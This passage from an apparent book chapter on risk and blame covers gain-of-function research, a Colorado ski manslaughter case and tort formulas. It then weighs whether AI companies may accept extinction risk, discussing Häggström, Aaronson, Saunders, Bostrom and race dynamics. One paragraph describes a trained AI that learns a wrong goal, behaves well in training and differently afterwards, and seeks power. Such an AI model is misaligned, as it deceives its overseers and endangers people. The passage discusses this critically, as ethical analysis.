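An experimenter can easily claim to have looked for a safer method and found none, so the claim's credibility depends partly on who did the looking. NIH had funded both H5N1 studies, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, and its parent department also applied the test of alternatives. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a personal stake to direct the risk assessment, just as scientists don't review their own papers. Yet scientists who use the safer methods compete for the same grants, so they aren't neutral either. It might be sensible for the experimenters and their rivals each to make their case to reviewers who won't get the money. Outsiders could check the result only if the reviewers published it. In 2014 Lipsitch and Galvani complained that the department's frameworks required a risk-benefit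 analysis, but that nobody had made one public.

The search also has to come early enough to change the decision. Wain-Hobson complains that the government commissioned Gryphon's study only after the H5N1 controversy began. By then the two laboratories had made their viruses, so it was too late for a safer method to prevent the danger. The 2026 policy requires a first analysis before scientists apply for funding. It also requires them to stop if their work turns out to be more dangerous than expected, which matters because biologists can't always predict what an experiment will produce.

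A safer method that nobody has paid to develop will usually look worse than one that laboratories have used for years, so funders who spend nothing on alternatives learn very little when they find that none is good enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists the development of safer alternatives among the options for Congress.

The hardest question is whether a safer method counts as a substitute when it provides only part of the benefit. Suppose a dangerous experiment would on average save 1,000 lives and kill 100 people, while a safer method would save 950 and kill no one. The experiment saves ten lives for each one it takes, but compared with the safer method, it saves only 50 more people and kills 100. Rejecting the safer method because it can't do everything would therefore do more harm than good.

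If the safer method would save only 600 lives, the experiment would save 400 more but kill 100 people. Someone who only adds up lives would now approve it, though a rule like the British test of gross disproportion might still forbid it. The scientists could also look for a safer way to do the same experiment. In 2012 *A Plea for Caution* called for restricting such work to a few laboratories at the highest biosafety level. Fouchier, too, wanted the research to restart only in laboratories with safeguards comparable to his own. These measures add protection but still allow the dangerous virus to be created, which most of Lipsitch and Galvani's methods avoid. If a safer method can provide nearly all the benefit, there is little reason to rely on the protection working.

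## A skier on trial: how blame grows with the risk taken

On April 20, 1997, the last day of the ski season, a lift operator named Nathan Hall finished his shift at Vail, Colorado, and skied down the mountain. He was 18 and had raced in high school. On a steep, bumpy slope he flew off a knoll, saw people below him and could not stop. His ski hit Allen Cobb, who was crossing the slope, and fractured Cobb's skull. Cobb died, and prosecutors charged Hall with reckless manslaughter.

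The fifth step of the argument is that people are responsible for the risks they take, even if no harm results. Courts seldom consider that idea on its own, because most such trials begin with an injury. But to decide whether Hall had been reckless, the Colorado courts had to consider not only Cobb's death but also how dangerous the skiing was and what Hall knew about the danger.

### How likely a death has to be

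*People v. Hall* (2000), a Colorado Supreme Court decision, describes the evidence against Hall. An expert skier saw Hall pass him at about three times his speed, heading straight down the slope with his ski tips in the air and his arms out for balance. The coroner usually saw injuries like Cobb's in people thrown from cars. In Hall's favor, a detective with eleven years' experience in the county knew of only two other fatal collisions between skiers at Vail.

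Two lower courts dismissed the charge before it reached a jury. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is careening down the slope a crime?* quotes one of the judges, David Lass, who accepted that death was possible but did not find "a substantial risk of death in the event of collision". The district court held that a risk of death is substantial only if death is "at least more likely than not". Under that test, playing Russian roulette on a stranger would not be reckless, because the chance of death is only 1 in 6.

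The state's Supreme Court used the same example when it reversed the decision and sent Hall to trial. It held that judges and juries must consider both the probability of a harm and its size. A risk of death can be substantial even if its probability is well below 50%, while a high chance of a trivial injury usually isn't. The justices thought Hall's risk of killing someone was "probably slight", but they thought a jury could still find it substantial.

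The probability also depends on how people describe the conduct. Skiing rarely kills bystanders, even when it is "too fast for the conditions", as the county court described Hall's skiing. Skiing straight down a bumpy slope, out of control and with people below, is much more dangerous. Philosophers call this dependence on description the reference class problem. Placani and Broadhead explain in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations* that the same event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class people choose.

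The Supreme Court told judges to look at the specific conduct. Installing a heater is normally safe, but a Connecticut court had found a substantial risk of death when someone wired a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit. The detail must have some limit, because a description that included Cobb's exact position would make the death certain. A fair description would probably include only what the skier knew, or could have known, at the time.

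### The parts of recklessness

Colorado based its definition of recklessness on the *Model Penal Code*, which American lawyers wrote as a template for state legislatures. Under the code, a person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do, given the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the person knows about. Someone who should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't is merely negligent.

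A jury therefore has to consider how probable the harm was, how severe it would be, whether the person was aware of the risk, and what reasons they had for taking it. In each of these examples the possible harm is a death:

| Conduct | Chance of death | Aware of the risk? | Reason | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing a revolver with one bullet at someone | 1 in 6 | Yes | Amusement | Reckless |
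| Operating on a patient who will otherwise die | 3 in 4 | Yes | To save the patient | Not reckless |
| Driving a truck with failing brakes | Low | Yes | To put off a repair | Reckless |
| Driving the same truck without noticing the brakes | Low | No, but should be | To get to work | Negligent |

The surgeon is over four times as likely to kill as the shooter, but has an excellent reason for taking the risk, while Hall took his only for his own enjoyment.

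Jurors can infer what a defendant knew from his training, and Hall's coach had taught him to ski under control. But they may not find him reckless if he was unaware of the danger, however obvious it should have been. People can therefore reduce their guilt by not looking for dangers. Clifford's shipowner sincerely believed his ship was safe by the time it sailed, so a jury might find him merely negligent. A prosecutor could answer that he was reckless earlier, when he still had doubts and chose to stifle them instead of inspecting the ship. A duty to look for dangers and record what is found partly solves this problem, because people who have had to do this can't easily claim later that they didn't know.

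Everyone on Hall's jury was a skier or snowboarder, according to Pique Newsmagazine's *Ski industry takes note of conviction*. The jurors acquitted him of reckless manslaughter but convicted him of criminally negligent homicide. In Colorado both crimes require the same degree of risk, but only manslaughter requires that the person was aware of it, so the jurors probably doubted that Hall was. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Skier convicted in deadly collision* reports that the jurors heard a recording from the emergency room in which Hall called himself an expert who had always been able to stay in control, and said, "It was just this one time."

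The skier could have gone to prison for six years but got 90 days in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Skier Gets 90-Day Sentence for Death*. Judge David Lass, who had earlier thrown out the charges, sentenced him.

Criminal trials reverse the third step of the argument. Prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the risk Hall took was unjustifiable, so he did not have to justify it. That makes sense when a court may send someone to prison, but it means an acquittal doesn't show that the person had a good reason for endangering others. British workplace safety law is an exception, since it makes employers prove they could not practicably have done more.

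### Paying for the damage

Civil courts mainly decide who pays for harm. The best-known American formula for judging carelessness comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor after two men from a tug had secured it badly. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank with its cargo of flour.

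Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He let *P* be the probability that the barge would break away, *L* the size of the resulting loss, and *B* the burden of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault for leaving out a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose an attendant costs $30 a day and the loss would be $50,000. On a quiet day, the barge might have a 1 in 5,000 chance of breaking loose, so *P* × *L* is $10 and the owner may let the attendant go ashore. If a storm or heavy traffic raises the chance to 1 in 500, *P* × *L* is $100, and the attendant must stay. In the actual case, the harbor was so busy that Hand thought it fair to require an attendant during working hours.

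The farmer who burned her stubble fails this test badly. If each villager's life is valued at $1 million, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 200 has an expected cost of $200,000, far more than four days of ploughing would cost. The formula is an ordinary cost-benefit test and doesn't include the extra weight that British law gives to safety.

A company that passes the test can still leave its neighbors with a lot of danger. Suppose a blasting company takes every precaution that is worth its cost, and each blast still has a 1 in 100 chance of doing $100,000 of damage, or $1,000 per blast on average. Under the Hand formula the company is not at fault, so the neighbors bear the loss. Under strict liability the company pays for the harm however careful it was, so it has a reason to blast less often, and to dig by machine whenever that costs less than $1,000 extra. The Hand formula gives companies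 a reason to look for such lower-risk alternatives only if a court treats the alternative as a precaution they should have taken.

American law applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Under a standard definition in course materials from Lewis & Clark Law School, such an activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not "one of common usage". Blasting is the classic example. Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability* notes that blasters choose the activity for their own benefit and almost certainly know that it is dangerous.

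Shavell (2024) supports the first condition but rejects the second, because the second exempts common activities such as hunting, construction and supplying natural gas, no matter how dangerous they are. Under the usual definition, a dangerous new technology could also become exempt from strict liability just by becoming common.

Strict liability does not imply blame. If the blasting was justified and the company was careful, it may owe its neighbor a new wall without having done anything wrong.

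### The lucky and the unlucky

If Hall had missed Cobb by a few feet, he would probably have gone home, because manslaughter and negligent homicide both require a death. Hall's lawyers wanted the jury to be able to convict him of reckless endangerment instead, which requires only a substantial risk of serious injury. The trial judge refused because Cobb had died, and the Colorado Court of Appeals agreed in *People v. Hall* (2002). A death makes just as large a difference on the roads. Open Casebook's *The Significance of Resulting Harm* points out that speeding is a traffic infraction but becomes homicide when it kills someone.

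*Results don't Matter* (Ferzan and Alexander, 2011) argues that the outcome should make no difference to punishment. It holds that people deserve blame if and only if they choose to risk harming others for insufficient reasons. *Only Culpability, Not Resulting Harm, Affects Desert* (Alexander, Ferzan and Morse, 2012) adds that the risks people knowingly impose on others show how much they respect them. Two skiers who knowingly take the same risk for the same reason are equally culpable, even if only one of them hits somebody.

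This view is also more lenient than the law in some cases, because Alexander and Ferzan would not punish negligence at all. Simons, in *Retributivism Refined*, describes a driver who speeds around a blind curve, confident that he can stop in time. Alexander and Ferzan would not punish him. If Hall was just as confident that he could regain control, they would have to let him go free too, even though Cobb died.

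The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the problem famous in the 1970s under the name "moral luck". Williams imagined a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not, and most people would think badly of him if he felt nothing. Nagel observed that people condemn a careless driver much more if a child happens to run into the road. Yet people also believe that nobody deserves blame for what they can't control, and Nagel saw no easy way to reconcile that belief with how they judge the driver.

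Outcomes can matter in other ways without changing how culpable someone is. A person who hurts somebody may owe the victim help or money. Outcomes are also evidence of how dangerous an act was. The coroner inferred from Cobb's broken skull that Hall had been going very fast, and without the collision there would have been less proof of the danger.

Suppose that 10,000 people ski as Hall did, and one of them kills somebody. If courts jail only that person, for 90 days, the average sentence is about 13 minutes per skier. Alexander and Ferzan would want the same punishment for everyone who knowingly took that risk, but the police can't watch every slope, and after a death they at least know whom to investigate. That practical reason for waiting until someone is killed does not apply if the first accident could be a catastrophe.

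### Does twice the risk deserve twice the blame?

Blame doesn't seem to grow in proportion to the probability of harm, though expected harm does. If a man playing roulette on a stranger puts a second bullet in the revolver, the chance of death doubles from 1 in 6 to 1 in 3. But he was already willing to kill somebody for fun, so few people would think him twice as bad. Smith's player, who chooses from 100,000 revolvers of which only one is loaded, doesn't seem 100,000 times less blameworthy either.

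When someone has a good reason to take a risk, doubling the risk can make much more difference to how much blame they deserve. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of dying without an operation, and the operation will cure her if it doesn't kill her. If it has a 30% chance of killing her, the surgeon has good reason to operate. If it has a 60% chance, the operation makes her more likely to die, and a surgeon who knows this and operates anyway deserves serious blame.

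This suggests that blame depends on how far a risk exceeds what the reasons for it can justify. Let *r* be the risk someone takes and *j* the highest risk their reasons would justify. If *r* is greater than *j*, then

excess risk = *r* − *j*

Suppose *j* is 1 in 1,000:

- with a risk of 1.5 in 1,000, the excess is 0.5 in 1,000
- with a risk of 3 in 1,000, the excess is 2 in 1,000

Doubling the risk has made the excess four times as large. Finding a safer alternative lowers *j*, because only the extra benefit of the dangerous option then counts as a reason. For example, ploughing would also have cleared the farmer's field, so the only reason for lighting the fire was to save four days' work.

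Nobody can really measure blame on such a scale, and the roulette example suggests that blame levels off when the risk is pointless. It is less clear that blame levels off as the number of people in danger grows, because someone who recklessly endangers 200 villagers instead of one has disregarded 199 more people.

### Leaders, staff and funders

Hall skied alone, but endangering millions of people usually takes an organization. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) discusses the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to a decision. Often each person knows only part of the danger. The *Challenger* launch director, for example, never heard the engineers' objections.

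Damages have to be divided so that the shares add up to the whole. In the barge case, Hand intended to split the loss from the sinking equally among the barge's owner, the tug's owner and the company that had hired the tug. Blame doesn't have to add up. If ten managers vote for a project that they all know is too dangerous, each is more than a tenth as blameworthy as someone who approved it alone. Otherwise, a company could make its managers nearly blameless by having more of them vote.

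It makes more sense to ask what each person knew, what they could have changed, and why they took part. Leaders usually have the most power to stop a project or fund a search for alternatives. If they discouraged people from reporting bad news, their ignorance is a poor excuse. An engineer who reports a danger and refuses to approve the design deserves far less blame than one who hides a failed test. Fear of losing a job may reduce the blame for staying silent, but it can't justify endangering thousands of people.

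Funders are farther from the danger, but they may be able to require an independent review as a condition of funding. Those who knew about the danger and paid anyway share the blame, while those the company deceived deserve much less. People who sell or pay for something that others may misuse fall in between. Alexander and Ferzan, in *Reflections on Crime and Culpability*, treat merchants as a hard case of this kind. A funder may also argue that somebody else would have paid, which resembles a defense AI companies use.

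Organizations can prevent some of these disputes by naming, before work starts, who must watch for each danger and who can stop the project. If something goes wrong, people will then find it harder to claim that it was someone else's job.

### When nobody can pay or be paid

A court ordered Hall to pay Cobb's family $18,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*. Northern Nevada Business Weekly reports that the ski resort settled the family's lawsuit for about $300,000. These claims were possible because the family was alive, knew whom to sue, and found somebody who could pay, and after a catastrophe all three conditions may be missing.

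Even the barge case had a small version of the problem. The law limited the tug owner's liability to a fund, and Hand noted that the fund might be too small to cover the owner's share. The company that had hired the tug would then have to bear part of that share.

The gap can be enormous when the danger is catastrophic. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets plans a project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage:

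- expected harm to others: 1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion
- expected payment by the company: 1/1,000 × $1 billion = $1 million

The company could remove the danger for $50 million. Under the Hand formula it clearly should, since the expected harm is 20 times that cost. But the precaution would cost the company 50 times what it expects to save in damages. Strict liability doesn't solve this, because the company can't pay more than it has.

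Lawmakers could require the company to buy insurance before it starts. The premium would put a price on the danger, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the project. But insurers also have limited assets and could not cover a disaster that ruined a whole society.

If the project could kill everyone, the company's expected payment for that outcome is zero, however rich it is, because nobody would be left to make a claim. The threat of a lawsuit is also weak if the victims survive but can't prove what made them ill, like the extra lung cancer patients in Hansson's example. The threat of prison isn't enough to fill this gap, because the people responsible may be dead, and a court can't make the punishment for killing a million people a million times as severe as the punishment for killing one.

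Placani and Broadhead distinguish between responsibility for avoiding a harm beforehand and responsibility for it afterwards. When nobody can be held responsible afterwards, the duties beforehand need to be stricter. A regulator could refuse to let the company start until it had spent the $50 million, shown that the danger was gone, and looked for safer ways to the same goal. Courts could also punish dangerous conduct before it hurts anyone, as a British court did when it convicted the Science Museum over its cooling towers.

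Such rules depend on regulators, who often know less about a project than the company does and have to rely on estimates, while a court can examine what happened. Liability may therefore work better when the company can afford to pay for the damage, since it can choose the cheapest effective precautions. But if nobody could pay for the damage, a penalty will influence the company's decision only if it can be imposed for taking the risk, before any disaster happens.

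## AI companies: whether they may run the risk

The physicists behind the particle colliders said that their machines couldn't destroy the world, but the leaders of several AI companies are building their technology even though they have said it might. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) collects some of their remarks. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". The same year Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25%. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

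In January 2026, Amodei complained about exaggerated, almost religious talk of doom, but according to SiliconANGLE (2026) he also wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 10% chance of it would mean 800 million expected deaths. Spread evenly over 20 years, that risk is about 0.5% a year, roughly 50 times the level that Britain's safety regulator treats as unacceptable for a member of the public.

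People who worry about this risk think that a machine could become far better than humans at the skills needed to gain power, such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behavior they like. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this shapes what a system does, but that developers largely don't know why the system does it. A system that had learned the wrong goal might behave well in training and differently afterwards. It could harm people without hating them, because power and resources help with almost any goal and people might be in the way.

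AI researchers disagree about how likely power-seeking AI is to emerge. In a 2023 survey, 40% of them thought there was at least an even chance that it would by 2043.

### A taxi driver and a lifting bridge

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, asks readers to imagine a taxi ride with two close relatives. A bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump it. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car.

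In August 2025 Altman was about to decide whether to release GPT-5, a new version of the model behind ChatGPT. Häggström thought that Altman had even more reason for restraint than the driver:

- The passengers know that the risk is 1%. Nobody has a reliable probability for a new AI model.
- The driver endangers four people to save five minutes. A new model might do far more good than that, but it might also kill eight billion people.
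- The driver asks his passengers first. Altman had asked few or none of the people he might endanger.

The comparison of stakes is the least decisive point, because both the benefits and the dangers are larger. Häggström doesn't treat a calculation of expected deaths as decisive, since theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He also sees no need to consider future generations when people alive today are in danger.

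He would accept a tiny risk, such as a model with a 1 in 10^30 chance of ending civilization, because even crossing a street could conceivably start a chain of events that ends in a world war. But he judges the current risk from AI to be well above 10%. He says others may dispute that figure, but developers have the burden of showing convincingly, before they release a model, that the risk is small. This is the third of the five steps, applied to AI.

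OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and no catastrophe followed. That outcome doesn't show that the decision was justified, any more than the farmer's luck with the wind did in his case. But Häggström's estimate covers the whole course of AI development, and he gives no figure for GPT-5 alone, so his argument is stronger against the companies' long-term plans than against any one release.

He compares OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which called for more research into the model's risks, to the Los Alamos report on igniting the air, but he wrongly dates the Los Alamos report before Trinity.

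### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. (In the German legend, Faust sells his soul for knowledge.) Aaronson confessed that his own parameter might be as high as 2%.

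Häggström uses "Faust parameter" more broadly, for the probability of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development. Under either definition, it describes one person's willingness to gamble. Someone who would accept a 2% risk has no obvious right to impose it on a neighbor who would accept only one in a billion.

Aaronson also noted that ChatGPT had, as far as he knew, killed nobody. He asked whether curiosity shouldn't outweigh fear until AI did at least 0.001% of the harm that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. That test is reasonable for ordinary accidents, which happen often enough to reveal a danger early. But a clean record is weak evidence that a rare catastrophe won't happen, as NASA learned from the O-rings.

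Häggström warns against applying the 2% limit separately to each new model, because the risks add up. If each release has an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one of *n* releases does so is 1 − 0.98^*n*:

| Releases | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |

The chance passes 50% at the 35th release. To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, the risk from each would have to be about 1 in 1,700.

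The risks may not be independent. If all the models shared the same dangerous flaw or all lacked it, surviving the first few releases would be good evidence that the others were safe, and the total risk would be lower. But if models become more dangerous as they become more capable, surviving the early releases is only weak evidence that later ones will be safe.

*On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes this reasoning further and argues that people who let themselves be talked into one gamble with extinction can be talked into the next, so they must refuse all such gambles from now on. The essay compares accepting them to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving all hundred rounds is (5/6)^100, or about 1 in 83 million.

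The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because people could limit the total risk instead. If they accepted a risk of 1%, then 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, the total would never reach 2%. A commenter on the essay raises another objection, that a successful superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might make the world so secure that nobody would need to gamble again. One large risk could then be better than many small ones. But a developer who relies on this argument has to show both that the AI is likely to be safe and that the safety would last.

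### Benefits ten times the costs

William Saunders worked on safety at OpenAI for three years and resigned after losing trust in its leadership. His *Principles for the AGI Race* proposes rules for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most things a human can do. One rule is that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Under this rule, benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms are not enough, but benefits ten times as large might be if the developers are confident that their estimates aren't wrong by a factor of ten.

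Suppose a company estimates that a system will save 1,100 people and kill 1,000. If the true toll is a fifth higher, the system will kill more people than it saves. If the company instead estimates 10,000 saved and 1,000 killed, the true toll could be nine times as high and the system would still save more people than it killed. But even a tenfold margin protects people only if the estimates are fairly good, and in the dispute over engineered flu, the two sides' estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million.

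Saunders also wants developers to examine costs and benefits with equal rigor and have independent people review the result. He thinks the evidence before Trinity was strong enough, but that a 1 in 1,000 chance of igniting the atmosphere would probably have been too high.

His other rules concern racing, which he defines as doing something otherwise bad for the world because the world would be better off if you won than if your rival did. A company that races should write down the conditions under which it would stop, keep checking how close its rivals really are, and compare the harm of a rival's victory with the harm of the race itself.

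An AI company should also seriously try the alternatives to racing. Negotiation takes few resources compared with racing, and it can't work if the company never tries it. The company could also stay in business but stop making its models more capable, and work on making the existing ones more reliable and useful.

Saunders saw little of this at OpenAI. He gives the company partial credit for one unsuccessful attempt, and for promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it instead if that project came close to AGI first. He considers the promise mostly unrealistic.

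### Surgery or Russian roulette

Even a company with no rivals could argue that the benefits of AI are worth the danger. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes this case in the most detail. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make the dangers of AI widely known, therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will soon die anyway without it.

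In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%

With a risk of exactly 97%, people could expect to live 42 years on average, two more than without superintelligence, although everyone would almost certainly die at once. The threshold also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be

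(1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, so *x* < 33%

Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. When he includes this kind of caution in his models, the optimal delays are longer.

Delaying the launch of superintelligence can make it safer, but about 170,000 people die each day in the meantime. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, and every death counts equally, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10% to 5% would justify waiting up to about six years.

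In Bostrom's more detailed models, it is usually best to wait no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses slowly. He often favors moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely, since researchers could learn most from studying the real system.

This is a serious argument for accepting some risk, but it doesn't show that a company may take the risk for everyone else. Unlike a patient deciding about his own operation, a company would be deciding for the whole world. Bostrom himself points out that people's interests differ. The old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, who would lose less by waiting.

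His calculation also counts only people already alive. Counting future generations could make the acceptable risk far lower than 97%. In his introductory note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that other important factors would affect the best timing.

Safer tools, such as AI built only for medical research, might also provide much of the benefit. Bostrom says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. Specialized AI might help to find treatments that slow the decline. A developer who justifies the gamble by pointing to deaths from disease should therefore first show that specialized AI couldn't prevent most of those deaths.

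AI might also prevent wars, pandemics and other disasters, and the LessWrong essay allows an exception if AI reduces other extinction risks by more than the risk it adds. If all other dangers together had a 5% chance of wiping out humanity this century, even an AI that removed every one of them could not justify a 10% risk of causing extinction itself on that ground.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, a more modest result than Bostrom's. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. If so, the people who decide when to launch AGI may be willing to take more risk than humanity should.

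### If others would build it anyway

A developer may accept all these objections and still say that quitting would save nobody, because its rivals would build the same system with less care. This is like the taxi driver saying that if he refused to jump the bridge, a worse driver would take the wheel and jump it anyway.

Whether it is safer for a careful company to build a dangerous AI system or to quit can depend on how likely its rivals are to build one anyway. Suppose the company's system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and its rivals' system has a 15% chance. If somebody is certain to build one, having the careful company do it saves 400 million of the world's 8 billion people in expectation. But if there is only a 60% chance that anyone else would succeed, the risk after the company quits is 60% × 15% = 9%, so quitting is safer.

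By staying in, the company may also make its rivals hurry. Suppose it has a 1 in 4 chance of finishing first, and the extra competition raises the risk from its rivals' system from 15% to 17%. If somebody is certain to finish, the total risk is

- if the company quits: 15%
- if it stays: (1/4 × 10%) + (3/4 × 17%) ≈ 15.3%

The company is more careful than any of its rivals, yet its presence makes a catastrophe slightly more likely.

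The industry's history gives this worry some support. As Häggström tells it, OpenAI's founders started the company partly because they distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later started theirs because they distrusted OpenAI. They wanted the technology to be in safer hands, but each new company also added a competitor.

Defenders can answer that a careful company, besides trying to finish first, can develop safety methods that its rivals copy and show governments that precautions are affordable. It could do some of this without building ever more powerful systems. But if Bostrom is right that researchers learn most from the most advanced systems, a company that stopped building them would be worse at safety research. How much worse is one of the main uncertainties in this argument.

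Every competitor can use the same defense. If they all do, they may all go ahead even though each would prefer that everyone stopped. Häggström compares this to always choosing the selfish option in a prisoner's dilemma, and says that explaining the companies' behavior doesn't excuse it. Even where the defense works, it justifies taking part only if the company takes every precaution it can without losing its influence.

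### Is China racing?

In the United States, people who make this argument often have China in mind. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that America should build a healthy lead so that it could later use part of it to make its systems safe. A country with a two-year lead can spend a year on safety and still be ahead, which isn't possible with a lead of one month.

Rendall and his coauthors see three dangers in this plan. America might lose the race. The race might cause a war, for example if one country attacked because it feared the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. And developers in a hurry might lose control of the AI. The plan also assumes that China would neither attack first nor refuse American terms, and that an American government would use its lead for safety. Rendall and his coauthors doubt these assumptions, and add that an American monopoly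 could help a dictator at home.

They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China doesn't obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to get there first. The United States has itself allowed exports of some advanced chips to China. Much of the lobbying about a race comes from the American technology industry, which has an interest in avoiding regulation.

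This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since a government might hide such a program, and China could start racing later. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. Under Saunders's rules, a company that uses China to justify its speed would need good, current information about what China is doing. The Manhattan Project shows why this matters. Many of its scientists had joined because of the German threat, but most of the project's scientists kept working after that threat was gone.

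The race among American companies is better documented, because anyone can compare the models they release. That makes it more believable that if one company quit, another would take its place. But the American government could impose the same limits on all of them, which it can't do to China.

### Nobody knows the probability

The companies' defenders can also point out that Amodei's 10 to 25% is a guess, as is every other estimate. Aaronson declines to endorse any detailed forecast of what AI will do, good or bad. Acting on a speculative danger may also cause real harm. Aaronson cites the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, sure that they were saving the world. In his view, they made the world burn more fossil fuel and so contributed to climate change.

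That is a good reason to consider what we would lose from a slowdown, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. If nobody can justify putting the risk at 10%, nobody can justify putting it at one in a million either. Rendall and colleagues make the related point that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. A company that goes ahead because nobody has proved the danger puts the burden of proof on the public, just as NASA put the burden on Thiokol's engineers.

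The benefits are just as speculative. Nobody has measured a superintelligence's effect on life expectancy, so a company can't dismiss a 10% risk as guesswork and then rely on a forecast of 1,400-year lives. Developers can fairly complain if critics demand evidence that nobody could supply. Saunders expects developers will never be able to estimate their risks as precisely as nuclear physicists can, so he would let them justify a release by carefully weighing its risks against its benefits.

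### Slowing down together

The defenses differ in how much they depend on rivals:

| Defense | Depends on rivals? | What the company would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Others would build it anyway | Yes | They would succeed about as soon, and with more danger |
| A careful developer lowers the total risk | Yes | Its good influence outweighs the pressure it adds |
| AI would prevent deaths | No | Waiting or using safer tools would cost more lives than it saved |
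| The probabilities are speculative | No | The risk is small, which ignorance alone can't show |

If all the leading developers slowed down together, none could say that a rival would take its place. Coordinated slowing is therefore the main lower-risk alternative to racing, and it could still deliver most of AI's benefits, though later. A short pause just before the most dangerous stage would also fit many of Bostrom's models.

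Researchers have agreed to stop before. The flu scientists' 60-day pause of 2012 lasted about a year. But they were a small group that depended heavily on public funding, while AI companies are competing for enormous profits. Governments would also need a way to detect cheating, and they might not accept the monitoring this required. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make any ban harder to enforce.

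Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early, so that people lose patience with it before it is needed. It might drive the work underground, to less careful countries or into military programs. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the pause, or never lift it. Most of these are arguments for a limited and well-designed pause, but supporters still have to show they can design one.

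Less ambitious forms of cooperation may be easier. Rendall and colleagues suggest that America and China share research on AI safety, since neither gains if the other loses control of its systems. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing doesn't require either side to slow down or to trust the other much.

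In September 2026 Amodei himself called for a slower pace in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to accepting evaluators. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would accept them too. Evaluators may find dangers sooner, but they won't slow development unless the companies act on what they find.

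President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues count his administration among the critics of AI regulation who cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

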